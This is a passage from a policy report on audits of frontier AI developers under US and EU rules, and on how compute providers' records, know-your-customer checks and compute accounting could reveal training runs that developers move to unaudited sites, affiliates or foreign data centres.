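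The bill went to two House committees on 23 July 2026 (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI package could reach a floor vote in December.

### Promises by companies

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the National Law Review, it describes four layers of control:

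1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An external auditor or evaluator checks it again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the findings and sees that the company fixes any problems.

A developer comes under the accord by signing it. The accord has no legal force or penalties, and it does not specify who may audit, how they should test, or whether anyone outside the company will see the results. It covers training as well as deployment, so its purpose would extend to a training run at a new site. But a signatory could hire an auditor for its main site only and still claim to have kept its commitment.

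Anthropic and OpenAI also promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. OpenAI's agreements with its four assessors, as described earlier, leave out the data centres it rents. Evaluators who work inside a company every day may hear of a move to a new site sooner than an auditor who visits once a year, but they have a right to examine that site only if their contract extends to new sites.

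### Training compute, company size or sale

A compute threshold picks out the largest models directly. Developers can calculate a model's total training compute before the run begins, so the threshold applies before anyone uses or sells the model. Only a handful of models had exceeded 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP by mid-2026, but Crowell & Moring cite projections of about 30 in 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

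The limit can also become too high as training methods improve. Developers can then reach the same capability with fewer operations, and a dangerous model may fall below the limit. The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary raise the compute, revenue and spending limits but not lower them. The bill lists more efficient algorithms and hardware among the reasons to revise a limit, which is odd because greater efficiency is normally a reason to lower it.

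Company size is easier to check, since accountants already examine revenue and spending. A size test also spares small firms. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, defends the spending test on this ground in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). But a revenue test can miss a new entrant that trains a very large model with investors' money before it sells anything.

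Suppose four invented companies have each trained a model above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

| Company | Revenue last year | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Illinois audit | FRONTIER Act annual audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established developer | $2 billion | $4 billion | $3 billion | Yes | Yes |
| Young developer with its first product | $80 million | $100 million | $1.5 billion | No | Yes |
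| Research company with no product | 0 | 0 | $4 billion | No | No |
| Profitable firm with one inexpensive large model | $600 million | $1.5 billion | $300 million | Yes | No |

The research company has spent more on AI than any of the others, yet neither text would bring it under audit.

Illinois's audit requirement also takes a long time to reach a growing company. A company whose revenue passes $500 million in March 2028 doesn't qualify until January 2029, and it then has 90 days to hire an auditor. It could complete several runs like Tarn's in that time, which is about a year. The FRONTIER Act measures the previous 36 months on the first day of every month, so the delay would be about four months at most.

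An audit requirement triggered by selling a model holds up best when developers relocate. A developer can train in almost any country, but its customers stay where they are, and a regulator can threaten to shut it out of their market. The threat is stronger in a larger market. Leaving the EU, for example, would cost a developer far more than leaving Illinois. Like the EU act, a sale-based requirement doesn't cover models that a company keeps for its own use.

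Lawmakers can combine triggers by requiring a company to meet all of them or only one. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act require a company to meet both the compute and size tests, so a company that fails either is exempt. Requiring only one would bring in the research company, but also firms that spend heavily on small, harmless models. Those firms might need only a short declaration rather than a full audit. For a regulator worried about displacement, including them seems a reasonable trade-off.

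### Affiliates, spin-offs and models that change

Having no revenue of its own would not by itself exempt Tarn's subsidiary from an audit, because both American texts add up the revenue of affiliates. The Illinois General Assembly included companies under direct or indirect control, but the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives mentions only control "through an intermediary". Read literally, the House bill would not count a subsidiary that Tarn owns directly as an affiliate, but would count that subsidiary's own subsidiary. This is probably a drafting mistake, but Congress should correct it because it affects who must be audited. Neither text defines control, so it is also unclear whether a joint venture in which Tarn holds 40% would count as an affiliate.

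Adding up revenue also doesn't put the whole group under one audit. In both texts, affiliates count towards the size tests, but the audit duty falls on the company that trained the model. If Tarn's subsidiary trains the model, it may need its own audit. Tarn might count as having initiated the training if it ordered the run. It is unclear whether Tarn's auditors would then be allowed to see the subsidiary's records.

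The FRONTIER Act has better wording in its provision on emergency orders, which would let the Secretary of Commerce stop work on a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. An order would bind the developer, its affiliates, their successors, and anyone who knowingly acts with them. The bill has no equivalent clause for audits. If a company transferred a project to an affiliate, an emergency order would still apply, but the auditors who might have found the reason for that order would have no clear right to keep examining the project.

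In a spin-off, a group turns part of itself into a separate company under different owners. Once common control ends, the old group's revenue no longer counts in Illinois, and the new company may wait years for its first audit. It is unclear whether the FRONTIER Act's 36-month total includes money the former parent earned while the two were affiliates. Both registration forms require a privately held developer to name people who owned 5% or more within the past five years. That would help a regulator see where a spin-off came from, but the new company has to register only if it already qualifies as large.

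The texts deal better with models that developers improve after pretraining, the first and usually longest phase of training. Both American definitions count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP threshold, so a developer can't stay below it by calling later training an update.

It is less clear whether the rules cover training divided between companies. Suppose one company does 7 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP of pretraining and its sister company adds 5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The total exceeds the limit, but the definitions refer to changes that "the developer" applies, and affiliates appear only in the size tests. Illinois partly addresses this by defining a person to include a group of persons acting in concert, so a court could treat the sister companies as one such group. The federal bill applies the same concept to emergency orders but not to audits.

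Developers can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one. Tarn could train a model with 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP at home, under audit, and let its subsidiary use that model's answers to train another with 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Neither American definition mentions the computing behind the answers, so the second model would appear to fall below the limit, however capable it is. The bill's emergency orders also go further here, and normally cover later models trained in substantial part on a banned model's outputs.

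American lawmakers have largely closed the gap on internal use. Both texts cover a model once a developer has trained it, even if no one outside the company can use it. The developer's safety framework must address internal use, and the developer must send the government a summary of the risks, every three months by default. The FRONTIER Act also requires its licensed verifiers to assess internal use. The EU's approach is weaker on internal use but stronger on foreign training, so a regime combining the strengths of both would cover models that a company either sells in the market or uses for its own work.

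### Private auditors or government review

Representative Josh Gottheimer, who co-chairs House work on AI, wants the government itself to review the most advanced models and has said that third-party audits alone are not enough. The newsletter amuseonx contrasts his proposal with the FRONTIER Act, which leaves the reviews to government-licensed private verifiers. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have proposed a bill similar to Gottheimer's approach. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, it would require developers above a compute limit to submit models to the Department of Energy for testing before release.

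Supporters of government review argue that a private auditor who wants another contract has a reason to be lenient with the developer that chooses and pays them. They say an agency has no such reason, and that it can keep state secrets and compel answers. Supporters of private audit reply that agencies would struggle to keep up with the technology. A National Law Review article argues that detailed government rules could quickly become obsolete, while independent auditors can test whatever controls a company uses at the time. The article concedes that an auditor paid by the company is credible only with safeguards for independence and scope.

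The FRONTIER Act has some of those safeguards. A verifier would need a licence, which the Under Secretary would have to revoke if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. The verifier would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not bargain over a draft first. But the bill would protect licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, with an exception for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. Fear of losing a licence would therefore have to deter most of the poor work that fear of liability deters in other professions.

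Government review depends on the government being both able and willing to do it. A Los Angeles Times columnist doubted that federal agencies were capable of it. A change of administration could also weaken an agency's reviews of every developer at once, whereas several private verifiers would be unlikely to lower their standards at the same time.

Coverage depends more on when the examiner looks than on who employs the examiner. A government test before release would catch any model entering the market, including one trained at an unaudited site abroad, but it would miss a model that stays inside the company. Auditors with continuing access to the company have a better chance of finding that model but may miss the foreign site. The two methods therefore complement each other. The FRONTIER Act partly combines them by allowing the Under Secretary to order extra assessments that reproduce or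 validate a verifier's findings, though private verifiers would still do the work.

### Whether audits protect the largest companies

Some critics fear that compulsory audits would entrench the companies that can most easily afford them. A large company can spread the fixed cost of a compliance department over billions in revenue, whereas a small competitor pays for the same paperwork from a much smaller budget. Amuseonx cites a June 2025 study by Joshua Levine for the libertarian Cato Institute, which treats audit procedures as natural places for large firms to capture regulation. Amuseonx adds that Vice President JD Vance was uneasy about frontier companies asking for the rules themselves. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported industry complaints about an "aggressive auditing regime" in an earlier draft of the legislation.

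Audit fees are a weak basis for this fear. A developer that only just meets the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion spending test spends an average of about $333 million a year. Brundage and colleagues' estimates imply that an AAL-1 audit would cost up to about 0.2% of that, and an AAL-2 audit about 0.3%. Even if staff time raised the cost tenfold, the total would be around 3%. The newsletter Amuseonx describes a laboratory of 12 engineers bearing the same burden as a giant, but a laboratory that had not spent $1 billion would not need an audit, as the newsletter partly acknowledges in its account of the tiers.

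Delay is a more serious problem. If only a few verifiers are licensed, a developer may have to wait months for one. A young company can run out of money in that time, while a large company can keep a verifier on a permanent contract. The bill would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, report every year on the number of verifiers and any barriers to becoming one. It would also start the verification duty only after the first licensed verifier has room for a client. Amuseonx considers the annual report too late and proposes published waiting times, written reasons when a developer fails verification, and a right to carry evidence from one verifier to another.

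Those proposals would help, but making it easier to switch verifiers also helps a developer look for a lenient one, a risk the newsletter recognises. One remedy would be to require the old verifier to give the new one its unresolved findings, and the new verifier to explain any disagreement with them.

Raising the size limits is the other common answer to entrenchment, but it reduces coverage, because an exempt small or new company can carry out a large training run without auditors. A lighter duty would be better than none. Exempt developers could report each run above the compute limit and where it took place, which would cost them very little and fill the gap in the regulator's list.

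### How the duties hold when a developer moves

The table below applies the texts to three moves by a developer that already meets the relevant conditions. It shows whether the duty continues, but not whether auditors would learn about the new site.

| Instrument | New cloud provider | Foreign site | Foreign affiliate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois act (audits from 2028) | Continues | Continues; unclear if nobody in Illinois can use the model | Group revenue counts; unclear whether the parent's auditors can see the affiliate's records |
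| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | No audit duty | No audit duty | No audit duty |
| New York's RAISE Act | No audit duty; framework duty continues | No audit duty; framework duty probably continues if New Yorkers can use the model | No audit duty; unclear how far the framework duty extends |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Testing duties continue while the model is on the EU market | Same | Same, for whichever company places the model on the market; unclear for internal use |
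| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Continues; may prompt an extra assessment of a very large developer | Continues for a company in US interstate or foreign commerce | Unclear, because "affiliate" may leave out directly owned subsidiaries |
| White House Accord | Promise continues, with no penalty for breaking it | Same; no rule on which sites auditors see | Unclear whether a signatory's promise covers its affiliates |
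| Embedded evaluators | Depends on the contract; OpenAI's four assignments leave out rented data centres | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract |

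## Bringing compute providers under audit

Tarn's auditors will learn about its foreign chips only if someone at Tarn mentions them. The company that rents out those chips already knows about them because it has to bill Tarn. Compute providers are therefore a useful second point of audit, since they have records of their large customers whether or not those customers have reported themselves to a regulator.

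Auditors can also compare the two companies' records. If Tarn names two providers but three providers name Tarn as a customer, Tarn's list is incomplete. The Illinois act and the FRONTIER Act don't provide for this comparison, because they require audits of companies that train models but not of companies that only rent out chips.

### What a provider can see

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) describes what providers know about their customers, based on privacy policies and interviews with providers. The table adapts its findings.

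| Information | Examples | What an auditor can learn | How a customer could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and payment | Company name, address, bank details, internet addresses | Who signed the contract and who pays | False details or a shell company |
| Chips reserved and duration | Chip type, number of machines, hours billed | The most computing the customer could have done | Very difficult |
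| Activity across the cluster | Power use, network traffic between machines | Whether the chips were busy and working together | Changing the pattern of the work, probably at a cost in speed |
| Activity inside each machine | How heavily the chips' cores and memory are used | A closer estimate of the computing done | Same |
| Content | Code, training data, settings | What the customer is training, and on what data | The provider normally can't look |

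Providers already collect the first three kinds of information to send bills and keep their machines running. Some also collect the fourth.

An auditor can learn a lot from these records without reading any code. If a customer reserves 10,000 linked chips for 90 days, the reservation alone shows that a large training run is possible. If the chips then run at a steady high load, exchange data in regular patterns and send little to the internet, the customer is probably training a model.

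Software can make this judgement automatically, but not yet reliably enough to trust on its own. In one set of tests, classifiers told apart AI jobs built on ten model designs with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues caution that researchers mostly ran those jobs themselves, on few types of hardware, so classifying jobs in real data centres would be harder. Even with a 5% error rate, a classifier checking 1,000 large jobs, of which 10 were training runs that the law covered, would correctly flag nine or ten of those runs and wrongly flag about 50 other jobs.

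A provider usually can't see which data a customer used, whether the customer ran a safety test, or what the finished model is for. An audit of the provider can therefore show that a large training run probably took place, but only an audit of the developer can establish what that run produced.

### Know-your-customer checks

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed adapting the checks that banks carry out on their customers. Their scheme would work as follows:

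1. The government sets a threshold in total operations, starting at about the amount used to train GPT-4, and revises it regularly.
2. Before a customer crosses the threshold, the provider establishes who runs and owns the company. Owners include anyone with substantial control or a stake of at least 25%. The provider also asks what the compute is for and, where relevant, who is subletting it.
3. The provider keeps a running total of each customer's chip-hours, with warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. It cuts off a customer that reaches the threshold without passing the checks.
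4. The provider reports customers that match a government list of risk factors, such as unclear funding or a request for far more compute than leading models need.

The threshold determines how useful the warnings are. Tarn's 10,000 chips perform about 6.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP a day at the speed assumed earlier. With a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, its provider would get the 50% warning on day 74 of the 90-day run and would never get the 80% warning. With a threshold of 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the warnings would come on days 37 and 59, and Tarn would have to pass the checks by day 74.

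In practice, a provider would often know sooner. Egan and Heim point out that customers usually have to negotiate an order of this size with a sales team, so the provider could start its checks when the customer asks for the chips. Billing totals also tend to exceed the compute used in a single run, because developers run experiments too, and their total compute can be two to four times what the training itself uses. A threshold based on billing would therefore catch some customers whose largest run is well below it.

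These checks would not be a third-party audit, because the provider would be checking its own customers. Someone would still need to check the provider, since companies may neglect duties that no one enforces. US regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting duties between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985. An auditor could test a provider's checks by choosing a sample of customer files and repeating the work, including tracing who owns each customer.

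### Four roles for providers

Heim and colleagues wanted providers to do more than identify customers. They proposed that providers act as securers, record keepers, verifiers and enforcers.

A compute provider acting as a securer protects the buildings, machines and networks that hold a customer's model. Heim and colleagues thought that the usual security measures, combined with good practice by the customer, would stop most opportunistic thieves but almost certainly not state-backed hackers.

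Record keeping means storing information on who used which hardware and for how long, then giving it to the authorities when the law requires. Providers already do most of this.

A verifier also checks a customer's statements against the usage data. For example, a customer might say it trained several small models when the records suggest it trained one large one. Heim and colleagues thought providers could probably confirm the type and size of a large job, but not which data a customer used or which tests it ran without seeing the customer's code.

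A compute provider acting as an enforcer can refuse to supply compute until the customer proves that it has notified the government of a large run. It can also slow the customer's work or close the account. Providers already have the technical means to do this.

Record keeping and verification improve audit coverage the most, because they give auditors evidence that doesn't come from the developer. Enforcement is more awkward, because a provider that has to cut off its largest customer when it finds a violation has a financial reason not to look. Heim and colleagues recommend keeping verification and enforcement separate. They also want governments to inspect providers through spot checks and possibly licences.

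### The Commerce Department's proposed rule

The US government began to adopt some of these ideas in October 2023, when President Biden signed an executive order on AI. The order required companies to report the location of any computing cluster that could perform more than 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second and had fast enough networking. It takes about 50,000 H100s to reach that speed at 8-bit precision, so Tarn's 10,000 chips would not have counted. The order also called for cloud companies to report foreign customers that trained large models.

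The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) set out the details for cloud companies on 29 January 2024. It would have created four main sets of duties:

- **Customer identification:** American providers would verify the identity of each foreign customer and its owners before opening an account. They would keep the records for at least two years after the account closed or the customer last used it.
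- **Foreign resellers:** Providers would ensure that foreign companies reselling their computing power ran similar checks. A provider that knew a reseller had failed to fix a problem would have 30 days to end the relationship.
- **Reports of large training runs:** Providers would report a foreign customer's run within 15 days of the deal or of learning about it. The report would name the customer and its owners and give the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates, the type of chip and the security measures.
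- **Compliance assessments:** The department would choose providers to assess according to risk. It could recommend changes and request an audit of a provider's identification procedures.

The audits would have covered how providers identified customers but not how customers used the chips. The training reports also did not have to give the data centre's location, a gap that matters when training or compute moves.

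Suppose Tarn is American, and the small foreign cloud company leases 5,000 of the 10,000 chips Tarn uses from an American provider and owns the rest. For the leased chips, the cloud company would be a foreign reseller and would have to identify Tarn's subsidiary. For its own 5,000 chips abroad, it would have no duty. The American provider might not have to report the run either. Tarn's run was smaller than the executive order's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and the department left the exact technical conditions to later guidance.

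Whether the rule applied to Tarn's run would also have depended on which company signed the contract. The rule did not apply to accounts whose customer and owners were all American, so if Tarn had only American owners and had rented the chips in its own name, its provider would not have had to report the run, whatever its size. The executive order made American developers report their own frontier training runs, as Heim and colleagues explain, so the government would have had to rely on Tarn to report any run above the threshold.

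The public had until 29 April 2024 to comment on the U.S. Department of Commerce's proposal, according to *Proposed Requirements to Mitigate Risks Posed by Malicious Use*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. President Trump revoked the Biden order on 20 January 2025. Two months later, AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, still listed the proposal as not enacted. That autumn, *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), a student article in a Harvard law journal, still described it as a draft.

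It is unclear whether the department has formally withdrawn the rule. The identity checks also drew on an order from President Trump's first term, so they may be easier to revive than the training reports, which came from the revoked order. For now, the rule's text is more useful as a drafting model than as a source of audit rights.

### Compute accounting at a declared site

Heim and colleagues describe two ways for a provider to estimate how much computing a customer did. The simpler one multiplies the chips' rated speed by the time the customer had them and by an assumed level of use. The other uses measurements, such as the chips' own counts of the instructions they have carried out. An auditor can extend either method from one customer to a whole site.

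Take an invented data hall with 1,000 chips, which an auditor examines for a 30-day period.

To check a provider's chip inventory, the auditor compares its list of serial numbers with its purchase invoices, then chooses 60 chips from the list at random and looks for them in the data center. If the list has 1,000 chips and 50 of them have left the building, there is about a 96% chance that at least one of the 60 will be missing. A missing chip may be working at a site that nobody audits. The auditor also picks chips in the data center and looks for them on the list, because sampling from the list can't reveal hardware that the provider never listed.

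**Calculate the capacity.** One thousand chips could have worked for a total of 30,000 chip-days.

**Obtain the usage logs.** The provider's logs should account for all 30,000 chip-days, including repairs and idle time.

**The auditor should compare the logs with other evidence.** Large customers declare what they ran. For smaller customers, the auditor can confirm the hours used from bills without asking what they ran. Maintenance records and power readings help check periods when the provider says the chips were unused.

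| Use | Chip-days in the provider's logs | Chip-days that other evidence supports | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarn | 18,000 | 15,000 (10,000 for training, 3,000 for experiments, 2,000 for serving users) | 3,000 |
| Other customers | 7,500 | 7,500 | 0 |
| Repairs | 1,500 | 1,500 | 0 |
| Idle | 3,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Total | 30,000 | 26,000 | 4,000 |

**The auditor asks about the differences.** Tarn finds records of a failed run that it had forgotten to declare, which used 2,200 chip-days. The provider shows that it used 700 of the "idle" chip-days to test new machines. That leaves 1,100 chip-days unexplained, or 3.7% of capacity.

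Whether the remainder matters depends on how much computation it could support. At 40% of their rated speed, the chips could do about 7.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in 1,100 chip-days, far too little for a frontier model. But the same 3.7% gap at a site with 100,000 chips over a full year would be about 9.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, about 1.5 times the compute used for Tarn's new model. A regulator should therefore set the permitted gap in FLOP, not as a percentage.

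The auditor also has to test the declarations, because Tarn could account for every chip-day and still understate how much computation it did. If Tarn declared that its 10,000 chip-days of training came to 2.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, the chips would have run at only about 13% of their paper speed. Tarn may have used them inefficiently, or it may have reported a third of the true figure. The auditor could compare Tarn's training logs with the provider's power and network readings for the same hours on a few randomly chosen days. Power readings alone would not be enough, because power use does not rise in proportion to the work done.

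Even a perfect reconciliation covers only the sites on the auditor's list, so it would not find Tarn's chips abroad.

### What cloud security audits cover

Cloud companies already undergo many outside audits. The best known, for ISO 27001 and SOC 2, mainly cover how a company manages security and protects information. FedRAMP, the US government's security scheme for cloud services, sets stricter requirements for more sensitive uses. Heim and colleagues suggest FedRAMP as an example for AI data centres.

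The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Cloud Service Providers (CSP)* (June 2026) adapt this kind of audit to AI. They cover areas such as infrastructure security, separation between customers, logging and identity controls. Auditors check, for instance, whether the provider reviews its policies every year, limits abusive traffic to its software interfaces, and has practised recovering from an outage.

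Some of these checks come close to compute accounting. Auditors confirm, under a control for application security, that the provider has measures of how it allocates resources. They also check whether they can see automatic responses to warning signs, such as unusual resource use by one customer. But a provider could respond well to unusual use while hosting a large training run that looks normal.

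Security audits are still useful to a compute auditor, who relies on usage logs and needs to know that nobody could have changed them. If a security auditor has already tested who can edit the logs, the compute auditor can build on that work. But a regulator should not count a site as covered just because it has a security certificate.

### Resellers and divided training runs

A provider that sells to a reseller may not know who is using its chips. In Tarn's case, the company that leased 5,000 chips to the small cloud provider would see only that provider's name on the contract. The Commerce Department's answer was to make American companies responsible for the customer checks their foreign resellers run. That would be better than nothing, but it relies on a company to police a partner that brings in revenue.

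An auditor could also check that all of a reseller's leased chips are accounted for, which relies less on goodwill. If a provider leases 5,000 chips to a reseller, the chips that the reseller assigns to customers, keeps for itself or leaves idle should add up to 5,000. The auditor can then trace the largest customers to their owners. The auditor would need the right to see the reseller's records, which the provider could demand in the lease.

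A developer can also divide a run among providers so that each one sees too little to report. Banks call this tactic "structuring" when customers split up deposits to stay below a $10,000 reporting limit. Suppose providers must report any customer that uses more than 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Tarn could train for 30 days with each of three providers in turn, using about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP at each, and none would have to report it.

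Heim and colleagues propose measuring the rate of computing as well as the total. Each of the three providers would then see Tarn using 10,000 chips at once, a rate high enough to prompt questions. But if Tarn used about 3,300 chips at each provider simultaneously, the rate would look modest too. Egan and Heim noted in 2023 that developers prefer one large, closely linked cluster, which makes splitting the work less attractive. That protection will weaken if training across distant sites becomes easier.

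Catching a run divided this way requires combining the providers' records. Competition law may restrict companies from sharing customer information with rivals, so Egan and Heim want US authorities to publish guidance on what is allowed. They also suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic technique that lets companies find the names that appear on several customer lists without revealing the rest.

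A simpler option would be for each provider to report its large customers to a regulator, which would add up each customer's compute across providers. The regulator would also need to know who owns each customer, because Tarn could use a different subsidiary for each contract. The reporting threshold for each provider would have to be well below the threshold for a whole run.

### Developers that own their data centres

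A compute provider is a much weaker check on a developer's claims when both belong to the same corporate group. Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI mostly use their parent companies' data centres. Together, these three developers account for about 52% of the compute in Epoch AI's estimates for the five largest developers.

Heim and colleagues would apply the rules to a company's internal computing too. The part of the company that runs the data centres would have to keep the same records for its own developer as for an outside customer. But both parts would still benefit from hiding a training run. Heim and colleagues see a similar danger where a provider and a developer are close financial partners, as with Amazon and Anthropic. They suggest closer outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers and, in the longer term, rules that keep providers sufficiently independent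 of their customers.

Auditors can reduce the problem by getting evidence from outside the group. They can compare the declared number of chips with the chip manufacturer's sales records and the electricity supplier's records of how much power the site used. Google designs its own AI chips, so its auditors might need records from the factories that make them.

Outside evidence is better for measuring a site's capacity than for showing how the company used that capacity. Auditors would still depend on the group's own logs to check use. They should therefore take more samples than they would at an independent provider and examine who can alter the logs.

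### Customers' confidentiality

Customers pay cloud companies to keep their data private, and some have good reason to fear an audit. Amazon, Microsoft and Google let customers encrypt their data and offer "confidential computing", which processes data in a protected part of the hardware where even the provider can't read it. If auditors required a way around these protections, thieves and foreign governments might use it too.

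Compute accounting doesn't need access to the content of a customer's work. Lu separates that content from usage figures, such as processing power and training time, and argues that US law probably allows the government to require reports of routine usage figures. Forcing a provider to hand over encrypted content, she says, could be an unconstitutional search, and making it write decryption tools would probably violate its free-speech rights.

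By this reasoning, the most vulnerable part of the Commerce Department's proposal was its requirement that providers report models based on their dangerous capabilities. Lu points out that the proposal did not explain how anyone would determine those capabilities. A provider might have had to look at the customer's data to do so. A reporting duty based on the amount of compute would be easier to follow and to defend in court.

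Usage figures can still be commercially sensitive. A competitor who learned that Tarn had booked 10,000 chips for the spring could guess when its next model was due. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers might report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. That would protect honest customers, but the regulator would have no total from which to calculate coverage. A better compromise would be for auditors to see individual records in confidence and report site totals, large runs and unexplained differences to the regulator.

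Technical methods could eventually let auditors check more with less access to sensitive information. In confidential computing, the hardware can produce a signed statement about the code it ran, so a developer might prove that it ran a particular safety test without revealing the model. Heim and colleagues reported in 2024 that nobody had fully validated this use in working data centres.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, proposes a different method for rival states. Devices on the data centre's network would record its traffic and give the inspector only a "hash" of each record, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed it. The inspector would later choose some records at random, and the operator would load the originals into sealed computers on site. These computers would release only the answer to a question both sides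 had agreed on in advance, such as whether the work broke a rule.

The draft aims for a system that uses existing parts and costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%. But the design still needs criticism on paper before anyone can test it in a laboratory. The draft treats zero-knowledge proofs, which mathematically prove a claim without revealing the underlying data, as an alternative once they mature.

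An audit regime that starts in 2026 should therefore not depend on any of these methods for checking the content of a customer's work. It can already use chip counts, bills, power readings and confidentiality agreements. Confidential computing may be ready sooner for ordinary commercial audits than for treaties, because a regulator and a company in the same country may both trust the chip's manufacturer, while rival states probably wouldn't.

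## Why and how activity moves out of audited places

When Tarn rented chips abroad, it changed its compute provider, the country where it trained and the corporate unit that signed the contract. Each of these changes can take work outside an audit. A developer can also take work outside an audit by dividing it differently between sites it already uses. Most reasons for such moves have nothing to do with auditors, but the moves still reduce coverage.

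### Four kinds of move

Developers that rent compute routinely change providers, and each new contract can add sites that an existing audit doesn't name. The developer, its staff and its home country stay the same, so people outside the company may not see this as a move.

A move abroad changes which government can send inspectors. A developer can often make the move without changing providers, because many cloud companies rent out chips in several countries. The auditors' contract with the developer may still cover the foreign site, but the home regulator may have no power over the company that runs it.

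A corporate group can transfer a lease or a training project from one subsidiary to another without moving any chips, and an audit contract that names only the old subsidiary no longer covers the work. The links between companies can also be hard to trace. For example, Singapore business filings reviewed by Reuters show that Apex Enterprise Solutions, a subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, financed a Malaysian company, Speedmatrix. Speedmatrix has links to Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). An auditor who searched for Alibaba's name would have missed the connection, although financing a company isn't the same as controlling it, and the filings don't establish that Alibaba used anyone's chips.

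Finally, a developer can pretrain a model at an audited site and do the later training somewhere else, or run the finished model internally at a site that auditors never visit. Some of this work is easier to move than the rest. Heim and Egan (2023) explain in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* that a large training run needs many chips joined by fast links. A finished model can serve users from many data centres, because each copy needs only a small group of linked chips. Reinforcement learning is probably somewhere in between. Much of it consists of the model producing answers for scoring, which a developer could spread over more sites than it could use for pretraining.

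Heim and Egan also describe a less obvious move, in which a developer sends its many small jobs to a cloud company to free its own chips for training. An auditor of the cloud company would then see only harmless work, while the large run took place on the developer's own premises.

### Chips, power, price, demand and rules

A developer may move because another provider has chips available in March and its own supplier has none until autumn. It may also move because it has run out of power. Tarn, for example, would need about 14.5 more megawatts to add 10,000 H100s to its old data centre, and a full building can't supply that. A lower price elsewhere is also reason enough to move for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on compute.

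Demand from users can have the same effect, because a company short of compute will look for chips wherever it can find them. The Beijing developer Moonshot AI launched its Kimi K3 model in July 2026. Around the same time, it suspended new subscriptions to keep enough compute for existing users, according to UA.News' *Moonshot AI sought access to Nvidia Blackwell chips in Europe*.

Rules can also push work out of a country. Audit duties, tax, data protection and export controls all affect where a company puts its machines. A company usually has several motives and may not be candid about them, but a regulator can look at the alternatives it had. If suitable chips were available at home at the same price and on the same date, avoidance becomes more likely.

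Tarn's motive doesn't change the coverage figure, but it does affect the remedy. A reporting rule will probably be enough for a company that went abroad for chips, but a company that went abroad to avoid auditors has a reason not to report the site.

### Chinese developers in rented data centres abroad

The best-documented case of AI training moving between countries began with American export controls. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but until November 2026 the rules mainly controlled where chips were shipped and did little to control who used them over the internet. An investor quoted in HeadTopics' *Nvidia AI Chips Still Reach China Despite US Export Controls* gave the example of a customer in Shenzhen logging in to a chip that sits legally in Johor, Malaysia. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*,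 noted in May that such rentals were legal even in data centres inside the United States.

In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, were training their latest language models in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia. According to Jacobs's summary of the report, *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore*, the companies leased computing from non-Chinese firms that owned and ran the data centres. The newspaper's sources said training had shifted steadily abroad since April 2025, when Washington tightened controls on the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The companies did only part of their large-scale training abroad and increasingly used Chinese chips to run finished models.

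Even then, export rules were only part of the motive. People involved said demand for training capacity was growing faster than China's own infrastructure, according to Techzine's summary of the same report.

The Financial Times named one exception, the developer DeepSeek, which had stockpiled enough Nvidia chips to keep training in China. The following month, The Information reported that DeepSeek was using thousands of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which smugglers had taken from data centres abroad. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of this and called such claims far-fetched. If the report is right, DeepSeek brought chips into China rather than moving its training abroad.

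In March 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported a much larger project. According to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*, ByteDance was working with a cloud company, Aolani Cloud, on plans for about 500 Blackwell systems in Malaysia. The systems would hold around 36,000 B200 chips in total, and the hardware would probably cost more than $2.5 billion. Investors set up Aolani only in late 2023, with a holding company in the Cayman Islands. Aolani said it followed all export rules and that its customers neither owned the chips nor had any claim over them.

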